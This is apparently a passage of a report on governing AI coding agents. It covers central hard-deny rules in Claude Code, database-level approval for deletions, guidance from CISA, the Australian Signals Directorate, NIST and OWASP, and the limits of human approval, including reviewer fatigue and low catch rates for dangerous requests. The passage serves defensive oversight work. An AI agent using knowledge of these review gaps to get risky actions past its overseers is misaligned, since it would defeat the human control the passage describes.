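Some products let administrators set controls centrally. In Claude Code, they can choose the default permission mode for the whole organisation or turn off auto mode. They can also add "hard deny" rules, under which the automated reviewer must never approve certain actions, even when an employee asks for them. According to Anthropic, an employee can still run an action in the built-in hard-deny category, but only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally.

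Central settings can also loosen controls. Garner Health used them to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, so the company no longer depended on manually maintained lists of permitted commands.

Fewer people use a restriction when they have to turn it on themselves. GitHub offers a read-only mode for agents that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and about 17% of users have turned it on, according to the protocol's maintainers.

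The approval and the limit on deletions should be in the database itself, or in a service that every request has to pass through. A harness has no record of which customers have unpaid invoices, and its settings don't affect a program that reaches the database some other way. A company may have to build these controls itself, since a general coding agent has no built-in way to identify a data owner.

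### Official guidance

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance announced on 1 May by the US cyber security agency, CISA (2026). It recommends human approval before high-impact actions, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records, and advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A strict reading would rule out using agents to merge customer records at all, and many companies already use agents beyond this limit.

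After the gym incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice for individuals and recommended having a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to make sure people can intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions and to document who is accountable for autonomous decisions.

NIST, the US standards institute, seems to be at an earlier stage. In August 2025, it proposed sets of security controls for AI systems, including systems with one or several agents (NIST, 2025). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes a later draft in which NIST asks industry how organisations should identify and control agents. In October 2026, the institute was still publishing a series of blog posts on the subject, including Booth's (2026) *Design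 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a list of ten voluntary practices, the same month. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that use them. If the merge had deleted the wrong customers, the company would, under these practices, stop the agent, keep the evidence, contact the people affected and strengthen its controls before restarting.

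OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, has published a top ten list of risks for agent applications in 2026. The six agencies include the list in their further reading and recommend OWASP's work for modelling threats. They also warn that existing frameworks, including OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, may miss attacks specific to agents.

### Fatigue and delay

The agencies offer no measurements of how well human approval works, and there are good reasons to doubt that more of it would help. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that human review isn't always advisable for companies that will soon run thousands of agents. If 1,000 agents each sent five requests a day, and each request took two minutes to answer carefully, answering them all would take about 167 hours a day, or 21 people working full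 time.

That workload would bring back approval fatigue, which at Gusto was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely, according to Anthropic. A second approver may also add less than a company hopes. If two people each catch 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and judge independently, together they catch

1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%

The real figure would probably be lower, because someone who knows that a colleague will also check may read less carefully.

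But the merge produces only one request, and the data owner can examine a sample before answering it. Hossain and colleagues found that fuller information reduced unsafe approvals in their experiment, although they didn't test approval by a data owner. Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues all studied people who judged requests alone.

Some actions can wait longer for approval than others. Cleaning up duplicate records that have been in a database for years can wait two days for the data owner to return from a trip. But a customer at the counter who is owed $40 shouldn't have to wait, so it makes more sense to let the agent pay small refunds without approval, up to a daily total.
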